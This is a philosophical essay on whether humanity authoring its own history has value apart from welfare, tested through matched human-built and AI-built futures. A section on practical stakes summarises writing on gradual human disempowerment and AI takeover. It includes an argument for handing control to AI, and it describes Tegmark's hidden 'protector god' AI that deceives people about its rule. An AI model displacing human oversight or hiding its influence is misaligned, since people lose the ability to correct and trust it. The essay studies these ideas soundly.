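# Collective self-authorship as a value of human civilization

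## What it would mean for humanity to author its own history

A group has collective self-authorship when it brings about its own history through its members' choices, efforts and understanding. Philosophers disagree about whether this is valuable apart from the good lives it may lead to. Two imagined futures illustrate the disagreement. In both, people three centuries from now live long and healthy lives, know a great deal about the universe, have just institutions and face no serious threats. In the first, humans achieved this themselves over many generations by doing the research, fighting political battles and repairing their own mistakes. In the second, AI systems did all of this work, and did it well, while people lived pleasantly alongside them. The question is whether the first future is better.

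Two such futures are matched futures: alike in welfare, knowledge, justice and security, and different only in whether humans or AI brought them about. The matching removes the usual reasons for wanting humans in charge. Someone who fears that AI systems would neglect people, or turn on them later, has a good reason to want human control in real life but no reason to prefer the human-built future here, because the two are equally secure by stipulation. What remains is whether authorship counts at all, and not how much welfare it would be worth giving up for it. (Whether anyone can really imagine such a pair without smuggling in some other difference is a problem of its own.)

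### Value for its own sake

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable for what it leads to. A vaccine has instrumental value because it protects health, which may have final value. Human control over human affairs has instrumental value on almost any view, since people who run their own institutions can correct them when they go wrong. The dispute over the matched futures is about whether human control also has final value.

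If a thing's value for its own sake depends only on what the thing is like in itself, then two civilizations that end up exactly alike, with the same cities, libraries and contented people, must be equally valuable, whoever built them. Philosophers have often conflated these two ideas, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as two names for one kind of value.

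Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, distinguish intrinsic value from final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. They call value intrinsic only if it depends on a thing's internal properties, and argue that a thing can also have final value because of its relation to something else. People may value an original painting for its own sake because a particular artist made it, however good the copies are. They may value a wilderness because no human has touched it, or a dress because Princess Diana owned it. One could object that the dress is only a means for an admirer to feel connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the wish for a connection may explain how the admirer came to value the dress without making the dress only a means. Similarly, a sceptic could say that people want a human-built future only for the pride it would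 give them, and a defender could answer that pride is their response to its value, not their goal.

This shows only that final value can depend on a thing's maker, not that a civilization's value does. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen treat the plausibility of such valuations as a separate question. The defender could also avoid the difficulty by attributing the value to the whole history rather than to the civilization at its end. The human work would then be part of the valuable thing, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen count a thing's relations to its own parts as internal, so the two histories would not be exactly alike.

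They also distinguish the features for which a thing is valuable from whatever gives those features their value. So someone who thinks that all value comes from preferences, and that authorship could therefore matter only because humans happen to care about it, can still hold that a human-built future is valuable for its human authorship. On such a view, the preferences of people alive now might even determine whether human authorship matters in a future whose inhabitants would not mind at all that AI had built their world.

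### A life and a history

The language of authorship comes from discussions of individual lives. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as "(part) author of his own life", a phrase that the University of London's *How to Live a Life* (2015) uses to introduce his account of well-being. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall holds that autonomous people lead their lives to a substantial extent on their own terms, and that doing so is one component of their well-being. Wall adds that many people think autonomy matters apart from anyone's interests, as when a physician must respect a patient's refusal of clearly beneficial treatment.

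Being the author of one's own life is different from sharing in the authorship of a group's history, and neither guarantees the other. In an AI-built future where people choose their own spouses, friends, faiths and pastimes, each person may be as much the author of their life as anyone today, though none of them influences where civilization goes. Conversely, an empire that digs its canals and builds its cities with forced labour has a history made entirely by humans, but hardly any of the workers direct their own lives.

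This affects what "alike in welfare" means. If Wall is right that autonomy is part of well-being, then matching two futures for welfare already includes each person's authorship of their own life. If people in one future have less of it, they must have more of something else that contributes to well-being. The comparison then isolates any further value in the group's authorship, which may be much less than people have in mind when they first recoil from the AI-built future.

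Humanity has no single mind with which to make decisions, as a person does. It never collectively decided to take up farming, for example. So it is not obvious what a species would have to do to count as the author of anything.

### Four grades of authorship

At least four different things could be meant by it:

- **Causing events.** What the members do makes the difference to what happens, whether or not anyone intends it.
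- **Choosing the direction.** The members settle which goals to pursue, with some idea of the alternatives.
- **Doing the difficult work.** The members solve the problems and carry out the plan themselves.
- **Understanding and endorsing the result.** The members grasp how things came to be as they are, and approve on reflection.

Four imagined ways that malaria could end show that people can cause, choose, carry out or understand an achievement without doing all four. In the first, farmers drain the wetlands for cropland over a century, which gets rid of the mosquitoes and stops the fevers. The farmers caused the end of malaria but may never find out that they did. In the second, a world assembly debates whether to spend its money on malaria or on clean water, picks malaria, and leaves AI systems to do the difficult work of designing, testing and delivering a vaccine. In the third, an AI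 planner picks malaria from a list of problems and assigns it to human scientists and nurses, who succeed after forty years of work on a goal they didn't choose. In the fourth, AI systems do everything unasked, and people later study the campaign until they can explain every step, and are glad of it.

"Grade" is slightly misleading because a group can have a later item on the list without the earlier ones. The list still helps locate the difference between the matched futures. Causation hardly separates them. Humans built the AI systems, or built the systems that built them, so even the AI-built future goes back to human acts, a little as a child's career goes back to the parents. Understanding does not obviously separate them either, since the two futures are alike in knowledge, and people who received their world may understand and like it as much as people who made theirs.

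The two futures therefore differ mainly in whether people choose the direction and do the difficult work, and a person who prefers the human-built future might have either in mind. The world assembly that decided everything and did nothing has given up little of importance if choosing is what counts, but nearly everything if the work is.

### Kant's universal history

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant stated the idea early and unusually bluntly in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784). Kant saw mostly folly and childish malice in human affairs, but asked whether they might still follow some pattern. He answered in numbered propositions, two of which bear directly on authorship.

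According to the second, the human capacities that involve reason can develop fully only in the species, not in the individual. Reason needs trial, practice and teaching because it does not work by instinct, and one person would have to live absurdly long to learn its full use. Its development therefore takes a long series of generations, each passing what it has learned to the next. Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher, had drawn much the same contrast in 1767, between other animals, which reach all the perfection open to them in a single lifetime, and humans, who build on foundations that earlier ages laid. Knutzen (2023) sets the two accounts side by side in *Unfinished Business*.

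The third proposition goes much further. Kant writes that nature has willed that humans should produce by themselves everything beyond the mechanical ordering of their animal existence, and should enjoy no happiness or perfection except what they have created by their own reason. His evidence is that nature gave humans only hands, without the bull's horns or the lion's claws. He infers that food, shelter, safety, amusement, insight and even goodness of heart were all to be "wholly [man's] own work". It is as if nature had cared more for human self-esteem than for well-being, and had wanted people to make themselves worthy of a good life whether or not they got one.

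That last ranking is the part that applies to the matched futures, but Kant's argument for it is less convincing today. It rests on his first proposition, that every natural capacity of a creature is destined to develop fully in the end. A reader who accepts evolution by natural selection has no reason to believe this. Humans have bare hands because of their ancestry, and it doesn't follow that they are meant to do anything in particular. Knutzen, who wants to keep a kernel of the older outlook, also rejects the beliefs that providence or natural forces more or less guarantee progress and that Europe leads the way. Without Kant's premise, the second proposition is still a fair description of how knowledge accumulates, but the third, that what people make for themselves is worth more than what they receive, needs a different argument.

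Humanity is also an odd sort of author in Kant's account, because for most of history it does the difficult work without choosing the direction. Individuals and whole peoples follow their own purposes, often against one another, and advance a goal they do not know of and might not care about if they did. Vanity, greed and the lust for power drive the process. Kant says that without them people would have lived like Arcadian shepherds, in perfect concord but with their talents undeveloped. He does allow that people who have seen the pattern may hasten it. An AI planner that set problems for humanity and left it to struggle with them would conflict less with Kant's third proposition than one that handed over the solutions.

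Kant noticed that, on his account of history, earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, and only the last get to live in the building the others put up. He calls this strange, but replies that it cannot be otherwise if a species whose members all die is to develop its reason completely. That may explain the arrangement, but it offers nothing to the earlier generations. We also can't call their labour a gift to their descendants, since on Kant's account they did not intend the result. The two matched futures share the same human ancestors up to the point where AI takes over in one of them. From then on, the heirs in that future live in a building that their ancestors began and AI finished. Whether this cheats the ancestors of anything depends on whether it mattered that humans finish the building, or only that it be finished.

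### Why the question has become practical

In 1784 only humans could do the work. As of December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In October, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

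In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described "gradual disempowerment", a process by which humanity might lose its influence over civilization without any AI system setting out to take it. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests tolerably well in large part because they could not run without human participation. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. That reason weakens once AI does the work better and more cheaply, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits can ignore its people. Companies and governments that keep humans involved on principle fall behind those that do not. Loss of human influence in one domain spreads to others, because firms that have replaced their workers can spend their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues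 think that this could end in permanent disempowerment, which they class as an existential catastrophe, and possibly in extinction, since other uses would compete for the resources needed to keep humans alive and flourishing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue mostly from consequences. Influence matters in their argument because people without it tend to end up badly served. The mechanism they describe would give no reason to object if the economy, the state and the culture kept serving everyone very well after the last important human decision. They leave open whether losing influence would be bad in itself. The matched futures isolate the case where people lose influence but are still served well.

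In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment." Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build decent day-to-day lives. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilization. Only disenfranchisement corresponds to a loss of collective self-authorship. By Bales's definition, humanity is not disenfranchised if the world follows the whims of one human dictator, even though almost nobody else has a say. Bales mostly sets aside whether any of the three is undesirable. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on this work to make the point that humanity could be disempowered in several of these senses without an existential catastrophe.

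In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) instead list permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse as an extreme endpoint, and they say it could occur even if people survive and prosper. One could defend this classification by arguing that prosperity without influence is precarious. If that prosperity were secure, the classification would depend on the claim that influence is valuable for its own sake, which a definition cannot establish.

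Some people reject the claim outright. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, replied to Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Much of the reply is about how likely disempowerment is. Davidson expects humans to keep owning the capital, and so to keep control of the income, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers or users did not want. (Legal ownership may not bring much control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them.) Davidson also asks whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, arguing that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could do better on every count. Davidson would judge decisions by whether they are good for humans, or are the ones humans would have wanted. By that standard, keeping humans in control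 could be a grave mistake.

People are already discussing what kind of AI should take over. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues for handing control to systems that reflect carefully on ethics and revise their judgments, so that the moral beliefs of people alive today do not become permanent. Its author adds that one can accept this argument and still think that handing over control would be bad.

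## Thought experiments: a future humans built and an equal one given to them

People who dislike the idea of handing civilization over to AI usually have several reasons. They expect the AI to be unsafe, its owners to be greedy or themselves to be bored, and they may also think that humans should make human history. Philosophers separate reasons like these by comparing two imagined cases that differ in only one respect. James Rachels used this method in 1975 to compare killing with letting die. In his first case, a man drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. In the second, a man enters the bathroom planning to do the same, but sees his cousin slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The motives and results are the same and the men seem equally vile, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

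Comparing the matched futures applies this method to authorship. If someone no longer prefers the human-built future when everything else is equal, they probably valued something other than authorship.

### Six things to hold equal

Each of the following could make the human-built future look better even if authorship were worth nothing.

- Welfare. Many people picture the inhabitants of an AI-built future as bored and listless, and then prefer the human-built one because its people have better lives. The match has to cover the whole history and not only its end, which may favour AI. If human researchers need forty more years to cure a disease, the people who die of it in those years count against the human-built future unless something else makes up for their deaths.
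- Individual chances to achieve things. In the human-built future somebody gets to cure the disease. If nobody in the AI-built future can do anything comparable, that is a loss to individuals, whatever one thinks about the group.
- Justice. Readers may assume that the owners of the AI systems kept most of the benefits. They may also forget how much forced labour went into actual human history.
- Security. People who cannot repair the systems that keep them alive are in danger if those systems fail.
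- Consent. An AI that seized power wronged people even if it governs them well. (Michael Walzer's imagined chemical, which would turn a whole nation into Swedish-style social democrats, has the same problem.) In a fair comparison, people in one future voted to hand over the work and people in the other voted, by the same majority, to carry on themselves.
- Knowledge of where the world came from. If people in the AI-built future wrongly believe that humans built it, a reader may object only to the deception.

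Consent and individual achievement are hard to match across the two futures. A vote to hand over the work is itself a momentous choice of direction, so the people who cast it have authored part of their history. The futures then differ only in who makes the later choices and does the work. Achievement is hard to match because curing a disease, for example, is both a personal success and a piece of humanity's history. Nobody can give people in the AI-built future exactly the same achievements without turning them into builders. A thought experiment can only compensate them with other things, such as better symphonies or harder mountains to climb. Alternatively, it can compare people born after both civilizations have finished the great work, so that neither group has any of it left to do.

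### Striving and possessing

The German writer Gotthold Ephraim Lessing offered an early version of the choice. WIST's *Lessing, Gotthold* traces the passage to *Eine Duplik* (1778), a pamphlet from a dispute over the Bible. Lessing imagines God holding all truth in his right hand and only the drive to seek it in his left, and says he would humbly take the left. The version on the quotation site Quotewise includes the condition that the seeker will always err.

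That condition makes what the two hands offer very unequal. Lessing would give up ever reaching the truth in order to keep striving for it, whereas a defender of the human-built future needs to claim only that striving makes it better than an otherwise equal future that humans were given.

His reasons also concern the effects on the person. The search enlarges someone's powers, while possession makes people "inactive, lazy and proud", as translated in *Philosophical and Theological Writings*. If people in the AI-built future are as active and modest as anyone else, the complaint about laziness and pride doesn't apply. That the search enlarges people's powers is a better reason, but this doesn't require new discoveries, since mathematics students enlarge their powers every day on problems solved long ago.

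Lessing was less troubled by gifts to the species. In *The Education of the Human Race* (1777, in English in the GHDI document archive), he writes that revelation gives humanity nothing that unaided reason could not reach, but gives it sooner. He worries that such a gift may not last. Even if the first man had received the idea of a single God, he says, people who had not worked it out for themselves would soon have broken it up into many. This worry gives no reason to refuse a gift that people can understand and keep.

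### The Culture without its Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, came closest to comparing the matched futures in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). The essay is about the Culture, the spacefaring society in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its people live for about four hundred years in perfect health and without money, and superintelligent AIs called Minds run their ships and habitats. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who defeats the White Witch while the human children are "just along for the ride". He asks whether readers wouldn't prefer the same quality of life, in the same world, with no Minds to take the role of main character.

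An imagined opponent in the essay replies that nobody could remove the Minds and keep the technology and wealth. Yudkowsky answers that the Minds must then be a necessary evil. This doesn't follow, since someone can think the Minds indispensable without thinking that the Culture would be any better if it could do without them. But his answer does apply to people who would gladly remove the Minds if they could keep the technology and wealth, because they already see the Minds as a drawback.

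Although Yudkowsky stipulates an equal quality of life, most of the essay's reasons are about individuals. People in the Culture ask a Mind for what they want instead of working out how to get it. They don't grow cleverer with age, and they "need to be needed". In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks agrees that people hate to feel useless. He writes that the Culture's humans would find mere enjoyment slightly empty. They therefore rely on Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilizations, to feel useful at second hand through its good works.

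Yudkowsky proposes either keeping superintelligences away from human-level people or giving those people a different emotional makeup. The second remedy would leave the Minds in charge of history, so it would solve the problem only if the problem was how people felt.

The essay also varies whether the Minds are present, separately from who built the world. Minds could have built the Culture and then left, or they could live in it and do nothing while humans built it. Yudkowsky mainly objects to living alongside superior persons, which is why the essay recommends that the first superintelligence have no consciousness, if possible. But the essay also suggests that humans might prefer to grow wiser and then decide for themselves what sort of galaxy to create. That concern is about authorship, specifically choosing the direction, and would allow AI to do much of the difficult work.

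### Nothing left to do

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that Bostrom distinguishes between shallow redundancy, in which machines take people's jobs, and deep redundancy, in which almost everything people might do becomes unnecessary. For example, exercise is unnecessary if tiny robots can condition a sleeping body, and study is unnecessary if an AI can edit knowledge into the brain.

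Deep redundancy would arise just as surely if humans, rather than AI, had solved everything, because their great-grandchildren would own the same tiny robots. So if someone who recoils from Bostrom's world would recoil equally from one that humans had finished, they dislike its being finished, regardless of who finished it.

Bostrom asks what could give individual lives a point, and his answers work in either future. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, arranges them by how demanding a person is. Someone who only wants more than drugged bliss can study art. Someone who wants a risk of failure can climb Everest without using the available teleporter. Someone who insists on making a difference can climb it because a friend has pledged to be sad otherwise, though Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. Such "artificial purpose" is still useful for the matched futures, because it gives people in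 the AI-built future more chances to achieve things.

Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might compensate for a lack of meaning without explaining how to weigh one against the other. Comparing a future humans built with an otherwise equal one given to them avoids this difficulty. Neither future has other advantages to weigh, so a reader only needs to say which is better.

### Hidden guardians and machines

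*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes the twelve possible futures with AI that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017). In the "protector god" scenario, an almost all-powerful AI maximizes human happiness but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

People under the protector have nearly the same experiences they would have if they were in control. But they never agreed to its rule, and many are wrong about who is responsible for what, so a reader who dislikes the scenario may only be objecting to the deception. Everybody knows about the AI in Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, and most people approve of it, but it also enforces strict rules. The two scenarios therefore differ in how free people are as well as in what they know. A cleaner test would keep the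 protector but put its rule to a referendum and teach every child about it in school.

How much authorship the protector takes away depends on how often it acts. If it stands ready to prevent a catastrophe but humans never need it, humans did everything. Yudkowsky's case badly needs a way to equalise security between the two futures. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* argued that humans require the Minds as protection against people who seek glory in war. Security would be equal if both futures had the same protector and it never had to act in either. Some people would still resent living at its mercy, but they would have equal reason to do so in both futures.

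Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives a person any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. Nozick thought people should refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not only feel as if they had done them. In a version for a whole society, everyone would plug in together and experience three centuries of building a civilization while AI systems tended the tanks.

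People who refuse to plug in may want authorship, but they may also want contact with reality or prefer to stay where they are. Experimenters have found that people's answers depend on how the choice is framed. People who plug in together still keep some authorship, because a theorem they prove inside the machine is really proved, and the laws they pass there govern how they really treat one another. People who plug in also need not be victims. *Book Review* considers bored utopians who choose to spend a century as Napoleon with little or no memory of their former lives.

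Nozick also imagined a less famous "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever results a person would have produced. Scaled up to humanity, it would deliver the vaccines, theorems and constitutions that humans would have come up with over three centuries. These would all be real, and nobody could complain that an AI had chosen alien goals. Such machines disturbed Nozick because they would live people's lives for them. The result machine suits the matched futures better than his experience machine does, because someone reluctant to use it cannot be objecting to an illusion.

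### Everyone inherits the world

A woman born in 2200 inherits her world whether her ancestors or AI made it. She did not invent its vaccines or write its older laws, just as nobody alive today invented writing or the plough. So if the human-built future is better, it cannot be because she earned what she has.

A defender might answer that she can continue the work, but that is an individual chance to achieve something, and the comparison holds those chances equal. Her pride in what humans did doesn't help either. The pleasant feeling counts as welfare, which is also held equal, and if pride is valuable as a fitting response, there must already be something good for it to respond to. The defender could also point to the earlier scientists and reformers who did the building. Their lives differ from those of their contemporaries in the AI-built future, but the comparison has already balanced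 the two sets of lives against each other.

Suppose two people inherit identical farms, one from great-grandparents who cleared the land themselves and the other from a rich stranger who bought it ready for planting. Neither heir did any of the work, so if the first farm is better, it is because of the family's history. In the same way, any extra value in the human-built future must lie in the history of humanity as a group rather than in any individual life. People who prefer that future but think that only individual lives matter therefore have to give up one of these views. The preference fits much better with the belief that groups can have goods of their own.

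The objection also makes group membership matter more. Most people alive in 1650 had no part in the scientific revolution. If the woman born in 2200 shares in it only because she is human, a defender must explain why the group that counts is the species rather than a nation or some wider group that includes the AI systems humans made.

### A planted scientific revolution

People's hopes and fears about AI affect how they judge all these cases. The following case avoids this by being set in the past. It is invented and has no published source.

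Suppose astronauts find an archive on the Moon proving that visitors from another star planted the scientific revolution. The visitors used forged letters and hints to supply every decisive idea, from Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, published in 1543, to Newton's laws of motion, published in 1687. Then they left for good. The theories are as true as before, and nobody is poorer or less safe. Many people would still be disappointed. But was anything missing in 1900, when nobody knew?

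Someone could say that nothing was, because the only bad thing is the disappointment, which began with the discovery. On this view, it would be best if everyone forgot about the archive. Someone else could say that humanity in 1900 already lacked an achievement it believed it had. The disappointed people would probably agree with this second view, because they would say they were disappointed about the seventeenth century and not about their own mood.

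Their disappointment doesn't prove them right. A family may be disappointed to learn that it isn't descended from a duke, even though its past was no worse without one.

Deception is a confound here too. A version without it would have the ideas come from a wrecked probe whose makers never meant anyone to find it, and the astronomers who copied them would honestly mistake them for a dead colleague's notes. Another confound is that people hate having things taken away. Reversing the story tests for this. Everyone grows up believing that visitors gave humanity its science, and then the archive proves that humans developed it alone. A person who would be upset by the original discovery but unmoved by the reversed one probably has no great attachment to authorship.

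In a milder, real case, many historians think that Copernicus used a geometrical device from Nasir al-Din al-Tusi, a thirteenth-century Persian astronomer. This may take a little credit from Europe, but not from humanity. Anyone who is bothered by the visitors' contribution but not by al-Tusi's is treating humanity as a whole as the author.

### What a matched pair can settle

A reader who still prefers the human-built future after all these adjustments has some evidence that they value authorship for its own sake. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because people cannot simply set aside their background beliefs. They may accept that the AI-built future is perfectly secure and still feel unsafe when they imagine living in it. Even a preference free of such influences could be mistaken.

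Shelly Kagan criticised arguments like Rachels's for a different reason in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). They assume that if a feature matters in one pair of cases, it matters in every other pair, and likewise if it doesn't matter. But a feature's importance can depend on what other features are present. Authorship might be worth a great deal in a just civilization and nothing in a cruel one, so a verdict about two comfortable futures may not apply to a choice between two grim ones.

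If the preference for the human-built future disappears when individual achievement and autonomy are held equal, a sceptic should also be careful about concluding that collective self-authorship has no value. It may be good partly because of what it allows individuals to do, and if so, the comparison removes some of its value before anyone has judged it. Epidemiologists would make the same mistake if they tested whether salt causes strokes by comparing only people with the same blood pressure, because raising blood pressure is one way salt does its damage. Someone who is indifferent between the matched futures can therefore still want humans to stay in charge of the real one, where nobody will be holding achievement and autonomy equal.

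## The perfectionist case: collective excellence as a human achievement

Perfectionists hold that excellence, such as knowledge, art and difficult achievement, is good whether or not it pleases anyone. They might therefore think one of the matched futures is better because it contains more excellence, even if nobody in it is happier. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good would have no reason to prefer one over another.

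Perfectionists disagree about what makes excellence good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) distinguishes two camps. Human nature perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, think a good human life develops the capacities central to being human, such as reason. Objective goods perfectionists identify excellent things without deriving their value from human nature. Thomas Hurka defended an Aristotelian theory in a 1993 book. His *Perfectionism* (2021) calls a theory perfectionist in a broad sense if it merely lists the goods, and in a narrow sense if it grounds them in human nature.

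Two well-known definitions of perfectionism leave out human nature. John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, describes it as a principle for maximizing the "achievement of human excellence in art, science, and culture". Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, writes of "the best things in life". Parfit wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a big enough population with lives barely worth living, on "muzak and potatoes", would be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. He suggested that losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall. He admitted this view sometimes seemed crazy to him, partly because there is a fairly smooth range of music between Mozart and muzak, with no obvious place to draw a line.

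AI seems to divide the two camps neatly. A perfectionist who only wants excellent things to exist can be content with the AI-built future, because a theorem is just as great when an AI proves it. A follower of Aristotle wants humans to develop their reason, so can't be content with a future in which AI does the reasoning for them.

The division is less neat than this, because Rawls's definition includes the word "human", and Parfit's best things are activities, experiences and relationships, not objects. An AI's symphony gives its human audience a great aesthetic experience, but no human has the experience of composing it. The only perfectionists who don't care who or what produces excellent things are those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls nonhumanistic, who think that great art and science have value beyond any effect on human lives. Other perfectionists need to explain what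 people gain by producing excellent things themselves.

### What makes something an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave such an account in the book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford (2016) summarises it in *Featured Philosop-her*, defining an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top is not, because the flight is easy. Winning the lottery isn't one either. The product can be worthless, since standing on top of a mountain does nobody any good in itself.

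Both conditions are fairly precise. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, explains that Bradford treats difficulty as purely a matter of effort, so tying one's shoes is difficult for a recent amputee but for hardly anyone else. Someone causes a product competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring it about.

Bradford explains why achievement is valuable by adding the will to the capacities that Aristotelians want people to develop. Difficult work exercises the will, and competent work exercises reason. Hassan (2015), in *Gwen Bradford, Achievement*, recounts her example of two equally good novels. Smith writes his in ordinary circumstances. Jones writes his while suffering from depression, after his house burns down, his dog dies and his wife leaves him. Bradford concludes that Jones's achievement is better.

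Hassan doubts that every kind of difficulty adds value in this way. Weightlifters make their task harder by adding weight to the bar, not by numbing their fingers. Jones's misfortunes had nothing to do with the difficulty of writing a good novel, and it isn't obvious that they made his achievement more valuable.

### From one person to many

Bradford's account is about agents who exert effort and know what they are doing, and humanity is not obviously such an agent. But people often credit groups with achievements, so it is worth checking whether groups can meet these two conditions.

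Competence carries over quite well from individuals to collectives. The classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred mathematicians several hundred papers, most of them published between 1955 and 2004. Hardly anyone has understood the whole proof, but each contributor understood a part and knew roughly how it fitted with the others, so their combined beliefs covered all of it. The psychologist Albert Bandura makes the related point in *Exercise of Human Agency Through Collective Efficacy* that what a group attains depends on how its members interact and coordinate, as well as on their knowledge and skills.

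Effort is harder to combine. Suppose a million volunteers each spend ten minutes labelling photographs of galaxies, and the result is the best map of the sky ever made. Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity towards difficulty. Otherwise, as von Kriegstein explains, a very long stretch of minimal effort would be more difficult than an hour of very intense effort, which Bradford finds as unacceptable as the Repugnant Conclusion. If the same rule applies to groups, the volunteers' slight efforts add nothing to the difficulty of making the map, and it is an achievement only of the few people who worked hard to organise the project.

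A task can be hard for a group even when each member's part is easy. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, each driver only had to steer to the other side of the road, but getting the whole country to do it at once took years of preparation. The planners made that effort, however, and to say that Sweden itself did, we would have to believe that a country has a will of its own. Without that belief, easy contributions don't add up to a hard collective achievement on Bradford's account. This matters less for science than for mapping galaxies, because a great many scientists have worked extremely hard.

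Hassan mentions a further condition, that achieving something means attaining one's goal. This rules out a lot of human history as an achievement, including the rise of farming, which nobody set out to bring about. The perfectionist can credit humanity with the eradication of smallpox or the classification theorem, but not with civilization as a whole, unless many generations have shared a project such as completing science.

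A more serious problem is that the matched futures already balance individual achievements. If a collective achievement were only the sum of its members' achievements, the human-built future would have no advantage left. Bradford's view suggests a possible reply. She thinks an achievement has some extra value because it unites the exercise of will and reason in a single process, and a defender could extend this idea from one person to many. A hundred mathematicians might each prove a difficult lemma. In one world the lemmas combine to prove a great theorem, while in another they are unrelated and AI proves the theorem separately. Each mathematician works equally hard and well in both worlds. If the first world is better, the extra value lies in how the mathematicians' work fits together, which isn't a feature of any one of their lives. This extension goes beyond Bradford's argument, and a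 sceptic can deny that the first world is better. But it is the most promising way for a perfectionist to argue that some value belongs to the group.

### A hundred theorems

Suppose in history A, humans prove 100 major theorems over three centuries. In history B, AI proves the same 100, and humans come to understand 60 of them. How the two histories compare depends on whether we count all the theorems proved, only those humans proved, or those humans understand.

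| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Major theorems that exist | 100 | 100 |
| Theorems that some human understands | 100 | 60 |
| Theorems that humans proved | 100 | 0 |

A nonhumanistic perfectionist looks only at the first row and so is indifferent. On Parfit's version, that row is less impressive, because 40 proofs that no human has followed are a little like symphonies nobody has heard.

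The zero in the last row is too harsh as a measure of achievement. It can take years to master a deep proof, and the process is difficult and competent. So give one point for each theorem that humans discover and half a point for each proof that people master after someone else found it. In history A, suppose that people other than the discoverers also master all 100. A then scores 150 and B scores 30. The half point is arbitrary, but any weight below one leaves some advantage to discovery. (Theorems that humans and AI prove together raise the separate problem of dividing the credit.)

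So far, A and B differ in how much people know as well as in who discovered the theorems. If humans in B master all 100 proofs, B's score rises to 50, and the remaining gap of 100 points comes entirely from who discovered the theorems. A perfectionist who cares only about human understanding should then be indifferent between A and B, while one who cares about achievement should still prefer A, at least until people in B find something else to achieve.

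These scores also assume that excellence adds up. Suppose instead that 99 of the theorems are worth 1 point each and the greatest is worth 20. In a third history, C, humans prove only the greatest theorem and AI proves the others. Adding up the points for human discovery gives A 119 and C only 20. Counting only the greatest discovery gives both 20, so on that measure humanity loses nothing by leaving the other 99 theorems to AI.

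Each way of counting has a drawback. Adding up achievements lets a million trivial lemmas worth a thousandth of a point each outweigh everything in history A, the sort of result that led Parfit away from totals. Counting only the peak makes the future matter surprisingly little. If humanity's greatest achievement is already in the past, perhaps Newton's physics or Bach's music, then nothing in the human-built future adds to its score, and the matched futures tie again.

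A compromise is to count everything but give extra weight to the best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version for whole lives, in which an added unit of excellence counts for more if the life already contains a lot of it. Squaring the scores does the same for theorems. A then gets 499 and C gets 400, so C has about 80 per cent of A's value instead of 17 per cent. On this view, it matters a great deal that humans do some of the most important work, but not very much that they do all of it.

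One could also value the first discovery of a theorem far more than any later one. AI could then deprive humanity of an achievement just by proving the theorem first. Bradford's account does not have this consequence, because a mathematician who proves a theorem without knowing about an earlier proof works just as hard.

### Is this only praise for an elite?

Most people in history A will prove none of the hundred theorems. Critics have long accused perfectionists of caring only about a gifted few. Rawls's example is Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote that people give their lives value by living for "the rarest and most valuable specimens". Scholars disagree about what Nietzsche meant. *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) rejects Hurka's reading, on which everyone has the goal of maximizing the perfection of the best. In *Nietzsche's cultural elitism*, Rowthorn (2017) thinks that Nietzsche was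 an elitist, but wanted people to support great culture voluntarily, without state involvement.

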